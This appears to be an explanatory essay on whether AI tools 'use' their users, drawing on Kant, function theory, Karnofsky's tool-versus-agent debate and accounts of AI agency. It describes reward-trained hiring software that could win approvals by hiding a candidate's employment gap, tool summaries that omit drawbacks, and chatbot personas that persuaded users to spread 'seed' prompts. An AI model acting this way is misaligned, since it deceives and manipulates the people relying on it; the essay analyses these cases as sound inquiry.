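# Do AI Tools Use Their Users? Agency, Reliance and Control in AI-Assisted Decisions

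## The question and its history

An AI tool is an AI system that people consult or direct for their own ends. A doctor might ask one for a likely diagnosis, or a traveller for a route. Often the system also sets out the problem, picks options to consider, ranks them and recommends one, which the person accepts. For well over 150 years, writers on technology have worried that people who rely on their tools in this way end up serving them. The older literature is mostly about houses, farms and cotton mills, and the newer literature is about software. Writers in both tend to conflate several different claims.

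In a hypothetical but realistic case, a recruiter has to fill one post from 400 applications. Software from an outside vendor scores the applications and shows the top twenty, with brief reasons for each. The recruiter reads the twenty, finds them sensible and approves the list. Someone who says that the recruiter "has become a tool" could mean one of three things. The first is that the software uses the recruiter's approval to serve some end of its own. The second is that the vendor uses the recruiter through the software, for example by training the next version on each approved list. The third is that nobody uses the recruiter, but the ranking steers the outcome. Steering means making one outcome more likely by changing what people believe, want or choose, and it needs no intention. The ranking excludes the other 380 applicants whether or not any person or machine intended that.

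Some of these claims can be true when others are false. A vendor can use people through software that has no ends of its own. Software without ends, sold by an honest vendor, may still change whom a recruiter chooses. The claims also require different evidence. An experiment in which recruiters follow a ranking, whether good or bad, is evidence about whether the software steers them, but not about whether anybody used them. Showing that the vendor used them would require knowing what the vendor was trying to achieve.

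The recruiter's decision involves seven steps. Someone has to frame it (what the job is and what counts as being good at it), settle the options (which applicants to consider), choose the evidence (which facts about each applicant to show), rank the options, recommend some of them, approve the recommendation, and execute it by sending out invitations. The software ranks and recommends applicants, chooses most of the evidence, and settles the options by cutting 400 applicants to twenty. If the recruiter kept the vendor's default criteria, the vendor also did much of the framing. That leaves the recruiter to approve the list, which doesn't give them control over what is on it.

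### What a tool is

A tool is commonly thought to extend what its user can do. *Is AI a tool or are you?*, an essay by the pseudonymous academic blogger hilariusbookbinder, describes a tool as "a means of increasing personal agency". Agency is roughly the capacity to act for one's own aims, though philosophers disagree about what else it requires. A rake is a tool because the person raking still clears the leaves, only faster and with less back pain. The essay treats increasing agency as a necessary condition for being a tool, not as a full definition. Whether a given program is a tool for a given person therefore depends on what happens to that person's agency, which has to be checked. Advertisements for "AI tools" pass over this point.

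*Just a metatool?*, by Jon Dron, who researches learning technology at Athabasca University in Canada, sets a stricter test with five conditions. A tool is an object, with a purpose, that can extend an actor's capabilities; the actor performs some organised action with it; and the action changes something other than the tool. Under the fourth condition, a dish sponge is a tool but a dishwasher is an appliance, because its makers have already organised the washing and the owner only loads it. By the same reasoning, Dron denies that generative AI is a tool. He counts the user's prompts as tools and calls the system that acts on them a "metatool", something that itself uses tools to do people's bidding. This seems right about the recruiter's software, since the recruiter does none of the ranking. But what we call the software may not matter. A person can consult a metatool for their own ends,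 just as they can consult a rulebook, and that wide sense of "AI tool" is the useful one for asking whether AI tools can use their users.

The common view had problems from the beginning. In *Politics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. A ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and, "in the look-out man, a living instrument" ("living tool" in other translations). Aristotle was defending slavery, and elsewhere he calls a tool "a sort of inanimate slave". The defence is worthless, but the look-out is a good example. He plainly extends the pilot's agency, so he passes the test for a tool. He also has eyes, judgement and purposes of his own, and the pilot turns the ship based on what he shouts. An instrument can therefore have aims and influence the person in charge, so calling something "only a tool" does not by itself settle whether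 it uses its user.

Aristotle also imagined lifeless instruments that could do the work of living ones. If every instrument could accomplish its task by "obeying or anticipating the will of others", and shuttles wove by themselves, masters would not need slaves. A shuttle could obey by waiting for an order, but to anticipate the weaver's will it would have to estimate what the weaver wants. That estimate could be wrong, or could shape what the weaver ends up wanting.

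### The reversal

On 14 July 1845, ten days after moving into a cabin beside a Massachusetts pond, Henry David Thoreau wrote in his journal that "Men have become the tools of their tools". He continued, according to the Walden Woods Project's *Henry David Thoreau Quotations*, that the man who once picked fruit when he was hungry "is become a farmer". Thoreau had upkeep in mind, since a farm or a house needs work every day and its owner arranges a life around doing it. He once threw three pieces of limestone from his desk out of the window because they needed dusting. In Thoreau's account, the farmer's past choices now constrain him. This is closer to steering than to use, because the farm has no goals of its own and no third party need profit from it.

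Samuel Butler's first piece on the evolution of machines, "Darwin among the Machines", appeared in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863. He reworked it several times before including it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872 as "The Book of the Machines", a treatise that has persuaded the people of an imaginary country to destroy most of their machinery. The treatise's fictional author argues that machines evolve much faster than animals do. People feed them, repair them and build more of whichever ones serve best, so machines thrive by being useful and people gradually become their caretakers. To the objection that machines cannot reproduce without human help, he answers that red clover cannot reproduce without bees, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system. A rival writer in the novel takes the more common view of tools, that machines are extra limbs outside the body, but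 loses the argument.

In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied meaning to mock Darwin and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book that he declined to name. hilariusbookbinder now makes much the same argument in earnest. Birds' nests affect which birds survive, and the survivors build similar nests, so one can regard a bird as a nest's way of making another nest. Similarly, AI systems are trained on human writing, and users' choices decide which designs get successors. hilariusbookbinder concludes that "AI is using us to evolve", and that this requires no intent or consciousness. This causal account may well be correct, but a history of selection explains why some systems spread without giving anyone an end. Using a person, in the strict sense, requires an intention that the person serve some end, so a nest does not use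 a bird in that sense.

The same essay also argues from dependence. Morphine gives a patient in pain more freedom, until the patient becomes addicted and loses it. People no longer remember telephone numbers or the layout of their town, and students who have a chatbot write their essays may not recall what they submitted. Where this happens, people do lose agency, but it doesn't follow that we are then "surely their tools", as hilariusbookbinder concludes. Someone who cannot get home without a phone has lost an ability, but that doesn't mean the phone is using them.

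Marx gave the idea that tools use their users its most famous wording in *Capital Volume One* (1867), where he wrote that the craftsman makes use of a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him". A hand tool moves when the worker moves it, whereas in a mill the engine supplies the motion and the worker has to keep up. His most striking evidence was the relay system of 1848 to 1850, in which manufacturers exchanged one set of workers for another without interrupting the work. He described the worker as a "living appendage" of a mechanism that ran independently of any particular person.

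Marx was criticizing the way capital uses machines, although the sentence, read alone, looks like a claim about the machines themselves. He took two descriptions of the factory from Andrew Ure, an enthusiast for the system. One, in which workers tend a set of machines with skill, fits any large-scale use of machinery, Marx observed. The other, in which a vast automaton has human beings among its organs, fits capital's use of machinery. He thought workers had needed "both time and experience" to learn to attack the way owners employed machines and leave the machines alone. He joked that economists who treated every complaint about that employment as an attack on machinery reasoned like Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife cut the traveller's throat and asking whether they meant to abolish knives.

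So the best-known statement that machines use people is, as its author uses it, a claim that owners use people through machines. The comparison with AI tools holds only partly. A mill hand worked the owner's machine for the owner's profit, while a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually does so for their own reasons. The recruiter is somewhere in between, since an employer bought the software and expects the recruiter to work at the pace the software allows. Dron gives an example outside employment. When a shopper searches on Amazon, Dron says, the results favour what Amazon would like to sell over the closest match. Dron writes, "If it is anyone's tool, it is Amazon's, not ours."

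### Tool AI and agent AI

The modern form of the debate began in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The critique appeared on the forum LessWrong and became the site's most-upvoted article ever, according to the forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky accused the institute of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and Karnofsky wrote that the program "has no reason to try to 'trick' me".

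Karnofsky distinguished tool AI from agent AI by what each does after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool AI summarises the calculation for a person, including the alternatives and the likely consequences, while an agent AI carries out the action. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from what comes after it, he expected that even very powerful systems could run in tool mode, and that this would be much safer.

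The institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". According to LessWrong's short entry on the term, his main complaint was that tool AI raises similar difficulties of specification and safety. One such difficulty arises in the seemingly harmless second step. No summary can include everything, and the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that it may leave out the one drawback people would care about, or present the plan in the most attractive light. Karnofsky's argument gives a reason not to expect map software to trick drivers deliberately, but much less reason to think that the display leaves their choices unchanged.

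The independent writer Gwern Branwen gave the economic reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that people want to be at their destination rather than to have good advice about routes. A human who has to approve every action also slows the whole process down. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if the human check takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed, a limit that competitors avoid by removing the person.

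Branwen's best illustration is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the human partners mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Branwen also argues that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful should never do worse than a tool, and will sometimes do better, because it can always restrict itself to giving answers.

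That last argument concerns only performance on the score the designers have chosen, which the user may or may not endorse. Chess also suits the argument because everyone agrees who won. Nobody knows for months whether a hire was a good one, and people may disagree even then, so it is harder to show that the recruiter has become a hindrance. Branwen allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but claims that the pressure for it will always be there, which is hard to dispute.

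The essay also returns to Google Maps, but draws a different conclusion. Directions are meant to be followed, and when very many drivers follow them, traffic patterns change "as drivers become appendages of the 'Tool' AI". "Appendages" recalls Marx, though here there is no mill owner. Each driver gets the quickest route available, but together those choices can make everyone slower. In the extreme case, known as Braess's paradox, opening an additional road can lengthen every journey because each driver's best route now adds to the others' delay. If that happens, software that exactly fits Karnofsky's description of a tool is steering the outcome.

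By late 2026 the leading commercial models can both give advice in a chat window and run as AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps and act on other software. Agents can often finish programming work that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, without a person approving each step. In hiring, an agent could write the advertisement, score the replies, email the candidates and book the interviews, with the recruiter confirming at one or two points.

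### Recommenders, assistants and rewards

Two kinds of AI tool recur in the evidence. A recommender system selects and orders the items a person sees, such as videos, products, news stories or job applicants. It typically uses records of what that person and others have clicked, watched or bought. A language-model assistant produces text in reply to a request. Its developers train a model on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to give answers that people find useful. A recommender mostly affects options and ranking, while an assistant can affect every step, including how the person frames the problem.

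Developers can train either kind on a reward. The system produces an output, some procedure assigns the output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs with high numbers more likely. Over many rounds this raises the expected total, E[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ], where each *r* is the reward at one step. Instead of training its recommender to predict what a viewer will watch next, for example, a video site can reward it for whatever viewing follows from its suggestions. Branwen notes that YouTube moved from next-video prediction to a reward-based method called REINFORCE.

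Suppose the hiring software can present a candidate in two ways, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the recruiter approves. Recruiters approve 60% of the time under presentation A and 50% under presentation B. If the software uses A with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 0.1*p*. This increases with *p*, so training pushes *p* towards 1. A may get more approvals because it describes the candidate's experience more clearly, or because it leaves out a gap in employment that the recruiter would have asked about, but the reward is the same in either case. The calculation does not assume that the software wants approval or has a concept of what a recruiter is.

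The provider, the company or body that builds or deploys the tool, decides what counts as a reward. For a recommender, it might be clicks, minutes watched or sales. For an assistant, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and use that model's predictions as the reward. For an agent that writes software, it may be 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The hiring vendor could have rewarded the tool for approvals, as above, or waited a year and rewarded it for hires who were still in the job and doing it well, which would take longer and cost more.

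## What it means to use a person

A short argument seems to dispose of the idea that AI tools use people:

1. To use someone is to intend that person's presence or participation as a means to one's own end.
2. An AI tool has no ends of its own.
3. So an AI tool uses nobody.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. One premise is that AI tools lack ends, which depends on what AI systems are like and on what having an end requires. Another is that using someone takes an intention. That depends on what it means to use someone, a question philosophers worked on long before chatbots existed, mostly because of one sentence in Kant.

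### Using and merely using

Benefiting from someone is not enough to count as using them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein gives the example of a runner who enjoys a passing stranger's singing. The runner benefits but does nothing to the stranger. One could add that using someone requires intentionally doing something to them in order to secure an end. A passenger who boards a bus to get across town meets this condition, as does a victim who punches a mugger to get free. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers while foreseeing that bystanders will be hurt does not meet it with respect to the bystanders, since the pilot does nothing to them intentionally.

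This definition is still too broad. Suppose an usher at a concert shoves a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall through a balcony railing. She intentionally does something to the spectator for the sake of an end, but she hardly seems to be using the spectator, who is only in her way. Kerstein's own account therefore adds that the agent must intend the other person's presence or participation to contribute to the end. In the hiring example, the 380 applicants whom the software cuts are like the spectator, because the list would be no worse if they had never applied. But a vendor that wants to train its next version on the recruiter's approvals does need the recruiter's participation.

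Most use in this sense is innocent. Waiters use customers to get tips, and customers use waiters to get food. A tourist who asks a stranger for directions uses the stranger's knowledge. On Kerstein's account, even a physician whose treatment saves a patient's life uses the patient, though Derek Parfit found this implausible. Kerstein leaves open whether someone who uses only a person's cells, or information about their social media activity, also uses the person, a question that matters a good deal for technology companies.

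Kant prohibits treating people "merely as a means". His example is a borrower who promises to repay a loan with no intention of doing so. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this. Philosophers disagree about what "merely" adds. If it describes the attitude of regarding someone as a mere instrument, the prohibition condemns too little conduct or too much. Parfit imagined a gangster who thinks of a barista as a device for getting coffee and would treat her in any way that suited him. He pays for his coffee and leaves, and he seems to have done nothing wrong.

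### Consent to being used

Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, argues that an agent uses someone merely as a means if she uses him for her ends without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent. On this account, someone can consent and still be used merely as a means. Suppose a genocidal dictator selects prisoners for dangerous medical experiments, and one of them, a radical utilitarian, sincerely agrees because the results might save lives. The dictator would have experimented on him anyway, so she uses him merely as a means, as she does the other prisoners.

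To genuinely consent, the person also has to know which end he will serve, how the agent plans to use him and what this will require of him. Consent is not genuine if it rests on deceit, manipulation or simple misunderstanding.

A viewer might accept a video site's terms believing that its recommender looks for videos she will be glad to have watched, when in fact the site trained it to maximise viewing time because it sells advertising. She has agreed to receive recommendations but not to serve as a means to advertising revenue, because she doesn't know that this is the site's aim. By Kleingeld's standard, the site therefore lacks her consent even if nobody lied to her. On Onora O'Neill's rival reading of Kant, the test is whether the person could have averted the use by refusing. If a repairman tricks a customer into an expensive repair, the customer can't refuse the trick because he doesn't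 know about it. A viewer who can turn recommendations off is in a better position, at least if the site merely kept quiet about its aim, so the two readings may lead to different conclusions about her.

The site could tell her its purpose in one plain sentence, without giving the formula for the reward. Explaining how it will use her is harder. A company that trains a system to increase viewing time sets the target but not the methods, so it may not know whether the system keeps her watching by offering better films or by reinforcing a worry. She could still agree to accept that uncertainty if she understood it, as volunteers do in trials of drugs whose side effects are not yet known. Terms of service rely on the assumption that agreeing to a general policy counts as agreeing to each application of it, but Kleingeld leaves open whether it does.

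In this example, the company is the one that needs consent. A case from Kleingeld applies to the recommender itself. At a music festival after dark, a woman sits on what she takes to be a large bag to keep out of the mud. It is actually a man in a drunken coma. An onlooker might say she is using him as a seat, but for Kleingeld, whether she uses him depends on her own reasoning, which involves only a bag. An onlooker could likewise say that hiring software uses the recruiter's approval, but that description is wrong for the same reason unless the software itself reasons about the recruiter as a means.

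### Use without intention

Biologists say that a tapeworm uses its host without meaning that the tapeworm has plans. The philosophical theory that best makes sense of this began with Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions". Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits it with reorienting the debate. Wright argued that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. The handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* applies the same reasoning to windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they can clear water.

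For living things the usual version speaks of "selected effects". As the philosopher David Buller formulates it, a trait has the function of producing an effect if at some point in evolution there was selection for that trait, over alternatives, because it had produced that effect. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, extends the idea well beyond biology. Roughly, an item has a function *F* if it meets one of two conditions:

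- It is a copy of earlier items that actually did *F*, thanks to the properties it copies, and it exists because they did.
- It is the product of something that itself has *F* as a function and normally achieves *F* by making things of this kind.

Under the second condition, a newly invented tool gets its function from its inventor's purpose. Both conditions depend on a thing's history, so a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A broken can opener is still for opening cans. Clouds make rain that fills rivers, but they are not for anything, because the rain they made in the past is not why clouds exist now.

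This suggests a functional sense of "use", in which one thing uses another if it has a trait whose function is to get the other to do something that helps the trait or its bearer persist or spread. A cuckoo chick's begging gets a reed warbler to feed it, and cuckoos beg this way because it got earlier cuckoos fed. Richard Dawkins devoted much of *The Extended Phenotype* to such cases. In *The Extended Cuckoo*, Spurrett describes them as cases in which a parasite's traits are expressed in its host's behaviour.

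The definition of use doesn't require harm. A flower uses a bee to carry pollen, and the bee gets nectar. Parasitism is functional use that leaves the host worse off, and a relationship can become parasitic or stop being so. Brown and Brooks, in *The six-legged smart phone*, discuss the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish but sometimes cheats by biting the fish themselves.

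### Six cases

| Case | Strict sense: does it intend someone's participation? | Functional sense: does it have a trait that persists because of what the trait gets others to do? |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer | No | Rarely, and trivially |
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Parasite | Not in any ordinary case | Yes |
| Corporation | Yes, at least through its managers | Often |
| Video recommender | Not if it lacks aims | Yes, if training counts as selection |
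| Chatbot | Not if it lacks aims | Probably, depending on its training |

The hammer's weight and balance persist because they help carpenters drive nails. But suppose the maker finds that hammers with yellow handles sell better and so keeps painting them yellow. The yellow then has the function of attracting shoppers, so by the definition the hammer uses them. This is harmless, which shows that functional use can be trivial. A thermostat has something closer to a goal than a hammer does, because it holds a room at 20 degrees, but it does this by controlling the boiler rather than by influencing people.

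A corporation can use people in both the strict and the functional sense at once, as when managers put seven steps into a cancellation page so that customers will give up and keep paying. Suppose a call centre drops the sales scripts that fail and keeps those that succeed, and nobody notices that the best one works by making callers anxious. The managers intend the callers to buy, so they still use the callers in the strict sense, but only the functional sense accounts for the role of the anxiety. One reader, commenting on the essay *Persona Parasitology*, objects that corporations have no "genome" to pass on with small variations. That is a good reason not to treat a company as an organism, but Millikan's definition requires only that past success explain the copying, and she applies it to customs and words.

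The two senses differ most clearly in the case of the recommender. If training rewarded viewing time, a tendency to suggest the next part of a cliffhanger survived because it kept viewers watching, so keeping them watching is its function, even though the system may intend nothing. But it is doubtful whether this counts as selection. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts one set of numbers, the model's weights. It doesn't breed from a population of rivals, and the same commenter objects that it involves essentially no reproduction.

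Philosophers have argued over this point while asking whether a language model's words can mean anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the model's errors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is less confident that models undergo the relevant kind of selection. Nicholas Shea's view, described in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), offers a way round this difficulty because it accepts three processes that can stabilise a disposition: natural selection, contributing to a system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses it because doing so produced food in the past, whether or not any rat reproduced as a result. It is hard to see why this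 kind of learning should count for the rat but not for the recommender.

Whether a chatbot uses people depends on which stage of its training we consider. While it learns to predict text, its effect on readers doesn't influence the training. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it arguably difficult to identify any function directed at the world in that stage. Later training on people's ratings is a better candidate for producing such a function, because the ratings help explain which of the chatbot's habits persist.

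A stranger possibility is that a chatbot character uses the person talking to it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published in September 2025, Adele Lopez described characters that persuaded users to post manifestos online along with "seeds", prompts meant to call up similar characters for other people. Most of the characters originated in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes one user who joked that "We are being used as copy and paste bots".

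Raymond Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the parasite, if there is one, is the pattern of text that spreads, and the AI character is more like a symptom. A character could then sincerely wish its user well even though the pattern it belongs to spreads by exploiting people.

The evidence for such patterns is thin. Lopez worked mainly from Reddit accounts, which over-represent characters that get people to post. A forum moderator who replied to *Persona Parasitology* had the impression that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level, and other commenters linked the decline to the withdrawal of GPT-4o. Lopez did see characters move to other companies' models. But if the patterns spread well by themselves, the withdrawal of one model should have mattered less, so that model's tendencies probably explain more than the seeds do.

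### Is the functional sense only a metaphor?

A cuckoo's "use" of a warbler differs from a river's "seeking" the sea, though a sceptic might call both metaphors. Cuckoo chicks beg because begging got earlier chicks fed, and begging that brings no food has failed. No river exists because earlier rivers reached the sea, and a river that dries up in a desert has not failed at anything. Millikan goes further by offering a theoretical definition of purpose, which, like chemists' identification of water with H₂O, need not match what speakers have in mind. She also holds that conscious intentions have functions, which coincide with their contents. If so, intending something is just one way of having a purpose, and we can speak of purposes literally even where there is no conscious intention.

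This is a better defence of "function" than of "use". One can agree that hearts are literally for pumping and still reserve "using a person" for agents who reason about means and ends. The historical definition also has an awkward result, which Millikan accepts. If a molecule-for-molecule double of a person came together by chance, its heart would have no function, however well it pumped. Similarly, a software bug that hides the pause button lengthens viewing from its first day, but it has no function until somebody sees the figures and keeps it for that reason. Viewers lose the same time before and after that decision. Someone who wants to know what a tool is doing to them therefore needs to measure its effects, because knowing its functions is not enough.

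The opening argument is sound about strict use if AI tools really lack ends, but it doesn't rule out functional use. The two also get mixed together in practice. ANU's *Smartphones* (2025) reports Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the university, as saying that phones frequently thwart their users' goals "in order to achieve the goals of the companies that make them". This describes a parasite that serves a company, and the company's intentions account for most of the blame.

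### What is wrong when nobody intends it

If no one intends the use, Kant's prohibition applies to no one. Functional use has no moral weight of its own either, as the yellow handle and the bee show. Even so, anyone who notices that a stranger is sitting on the man at the festival ought to tell her. Kleingeld makes the general point with the example of a bystander who could easily save a drowning person but walks on. The bystander acts wrongly without using the person. Similarly, if an employer learned that its hiring software won approvals by hiding gaps in applicants' careers and left it running, the employer could be at fault even though the software had used nobody in the strict sense.

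In another of Kerstein's examples, an elderly salesman threatens to reveal a colleague's sexuality unless she hands over some sales leads. She takes the threat for a bad joke, everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads anyway. Some philosophers think he has wronged her even though he did her no harm. When nobody intends the use, however, it is hard to see how it could wrong someone without harming them, so the complaint has to rest on damage, such as lost time, false beliefs or failed plans.

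The remedy does depend on function. If an accidental bug hides the pause button, fixing the bug solves the problem. If the system's training favours whatever lengthens viewing, that training may produce another trick after one is removed. Brown says that people can resist a parasite only if they can detect the exploitation and respond to it, and that phones often exploit people covertly. Brown and Brooks doubt that individuals can do either against companies that know so much more than they do. They favour legal limits on addictive features and on the collection and sale of personal data.

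## Whether AI systems have aims of their own

The argument that AI tools do not use people depends on the premise that the tools have no aims of their own. Whether they do depends on what counts as having an aim, and partly on the system. Four accounts of agency give quite different results for a video recommender, a chat assistant and an AI agent of the kind sold in 2026, such as one that spends hours searching listings, emailing landlords and filling in forms to find its user a flat near a new office.

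### Acting for reasons

Philosophers of action usually start from a view that Donald Davidson set out in the 1960s. On this "standard view", something a person does is an action if her beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. Davidson's example of a climber shows why the words "in the right way" are needed. The climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips. His belief and desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose.

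Whether a machine can meet these conditions depends on what counts as a belief or a desire. For functionalists, a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief in reasoning. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reject this approach but admit that it makes agency hard to deny to systems like ChatGPT. A language model can use a forecast of rain to advise someone to bring an umbrella without having seen the rain, just as a person who reads the forecast in a newspaper can.

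The recommender is the weakest case. It estimates how long a viewer will watch each video and picks one with a high estimate. One could call these estimates beliefs, but it is hard to find anything separate that functions as a desire. An assistant represents a lot about the world, and while answering a question, it arguably has the aim of answering it. The flat-hunting agent comes closest. Its instructions state a goal, and it writes out a plan and chooses steps based on what it expects them to achieve.

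A goal that came from outside could still be the agent's own, although some critics reply that it cannot. An assistant manager who books a meeting room because the boss asked still intends to book it, and nobody chooses to be motivated by hunger. A more serious difficulty is that the standard view requires beliefs and desires but includes no test for recognising them in a machine. Two people could agree on every fact about how the agent works and still disagree about whether it wants to find the flat.

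Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" avoids that dispute. Taking the stance towards a system means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that if this works reliably, there is no deeper fact about whether the system really has beliefs and desires. People already treat chess programs this way when they expect the program to protect its queen. The stance works in a narrow way for the recommender, since "it wants me to keep watching" predicts a lot of what it shows. It works less consistently for the assistant, because a small change in wording can alter its answer in ways that no change in what it "wants" would explain. It works best for the flat-hunting agent, since anyone who supposes that the agent wants to find a flat will correctly expect it to try a second website when the first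 is down.

This kind of success can come too easily. Dennett was willing to apply the stance even to a thermostat. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a related problem for a mathematical version of the idea, which counts a system as an agent if citing an objective makes the description of its behaviour shorter. A rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Its behaviour would then fit the objective of stopping the water, but only by accident.

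### What it would do if the world changed

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. This excludes the rock, which would stay as it was if someone widened the pipe.

Their main illustration is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

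0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left. It will also switch if someone moves the cheese. An experimenter who makes such changes one at a time can find out which variable the mouse controls and which outcome it is after, without assuming at the start that the mouse is an agent.

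Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it does not adapt. If someone swaps the heater for a device that cools the room, an installed thermostat will keep switching that device on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained on rewards. The policy is usually fixed after training, so the agent is the whole training process.

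A recommender with fixed weights therefore fails, while one that its provider retrains on fresh viewing data passes if the retraining is included. This leaves some doubt about whose aims these are, because the retraining process includes engineers and a company that chose the reward. Finding an agent in that process does not yet show that the machine has aims of its own.

Language models complicate this, because they can adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues point out that humans are easy to test, since one can tell them that their actions now have different effects. One can tell an AI system too. If its user mentions that landlords in this city never answer emails, the flat-hunting agent can turn to the web forms, and a chat assistant told that a command now deletes files can stop recommending it. The agent can also switch without being told, after its emails go unanswered. But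 if people started to prefer blunter answers, an assistant trained on their ratings would mostly carry on as before until the developer retrained it. So finding the flat may be an aim of the running agent, while winning approval is better described as an aim of the process that trained the assistant.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables the modeller includes. Suppose a video site tunes its recommender for advertising revenue, which viewing time helps to produce. Viewing time will count as the goal if the modeller leaves out revenue, but as a means to revenue if the modeller includes it. How coarse or fine the variables are may even affect whether the method finds an agent at all. The definition is still useful for asking what a particular system responds to, but it cannot give a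 list of the world's agents that everyone must accept.

### Having something at stake

For Barandiaran and Almendros, all of this leaves out what makes an aim an agent's own. They belong to the "enactive" school, which explains minds by starting from living bodies, and they require three things of an agent:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
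- Normativity: because it could fail to sustain itself, some things are good or bad for it, and it acts on norms that arise in this way.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself, more than its surroundings, is the source of what passes between them.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it benefits from sugar because its metabolism would otherwise run down, and it changes direction to get more. A hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed benefits from the movement but does not meet the third condition, because the nurse does the turning. In this account, habits and commitments can play the part in people that metabolism plays in the bacterium. For example, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right partly to go on being a philosopher.

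Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT fails the first two conditions because people keep it running and its training targets come from outside. It also largely fails the third, since it waits for a prompt. A recommender fails on the same grounds. Engineers have given AI agents extra memory, planning, self-checking, software tools and other agents to work with, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the machine somewhat more the source of the interaction. They compare a language model without them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes. An agent that works for hours from its own notes does better on the third condition than the systems they mainly had in mind, but no better on the other two.

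The first two conditions are probably not needed to decide whether a system uses people. They may well explain what it is to have something at stake, but a system with nothing at stake could still make a plan that needs a person's signature, obtain the signature and carry out the plan. Barandiaran and Almendros partly accept this. They write that extended language models might already count as autonomous agents if the term means only an automatic system that is good at long sequences of tasks. They also suggest that the lack of self-made norms may be a safety feature, since a system that made its own norms could revolt.

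### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi requires much less of an agent. He holds that language models have separated "the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent", and that the result is agency without intelligence. Floridi and J. W. Sanders had earlier defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment or exerts power on it, and had accepted that an earthquake qualifies. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier argues that, on this definition, calling something an agent adds nothing to calling it a cause. Van Lier also argues that intelligence is still needed, because a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user, who has to think of a suitable prompt and judge the result.

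van Lier wrote in 2023, and the second reply has lost some of its force now that agents complete many steps between one human message and the next. The first still seems right, and it matters for the question of use. An earthquake has great effects on people and no ends, so an account that counts it as an agent cannot tell us whether anything is using us. Barandiaran and Almendros turn Floridi's phrase round. They describe language models as collective intelligence without agency, because what the models can do comes from the writing of a great many people.

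### Whether consciousness matters

None of these accounts lists consciousness among its conditions, and the example of the bacterium suggests that the enactive account doesn't require it. Other writers do include it, such as Rehak (2025), who holds in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that agency involves an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise and a conscious decision.

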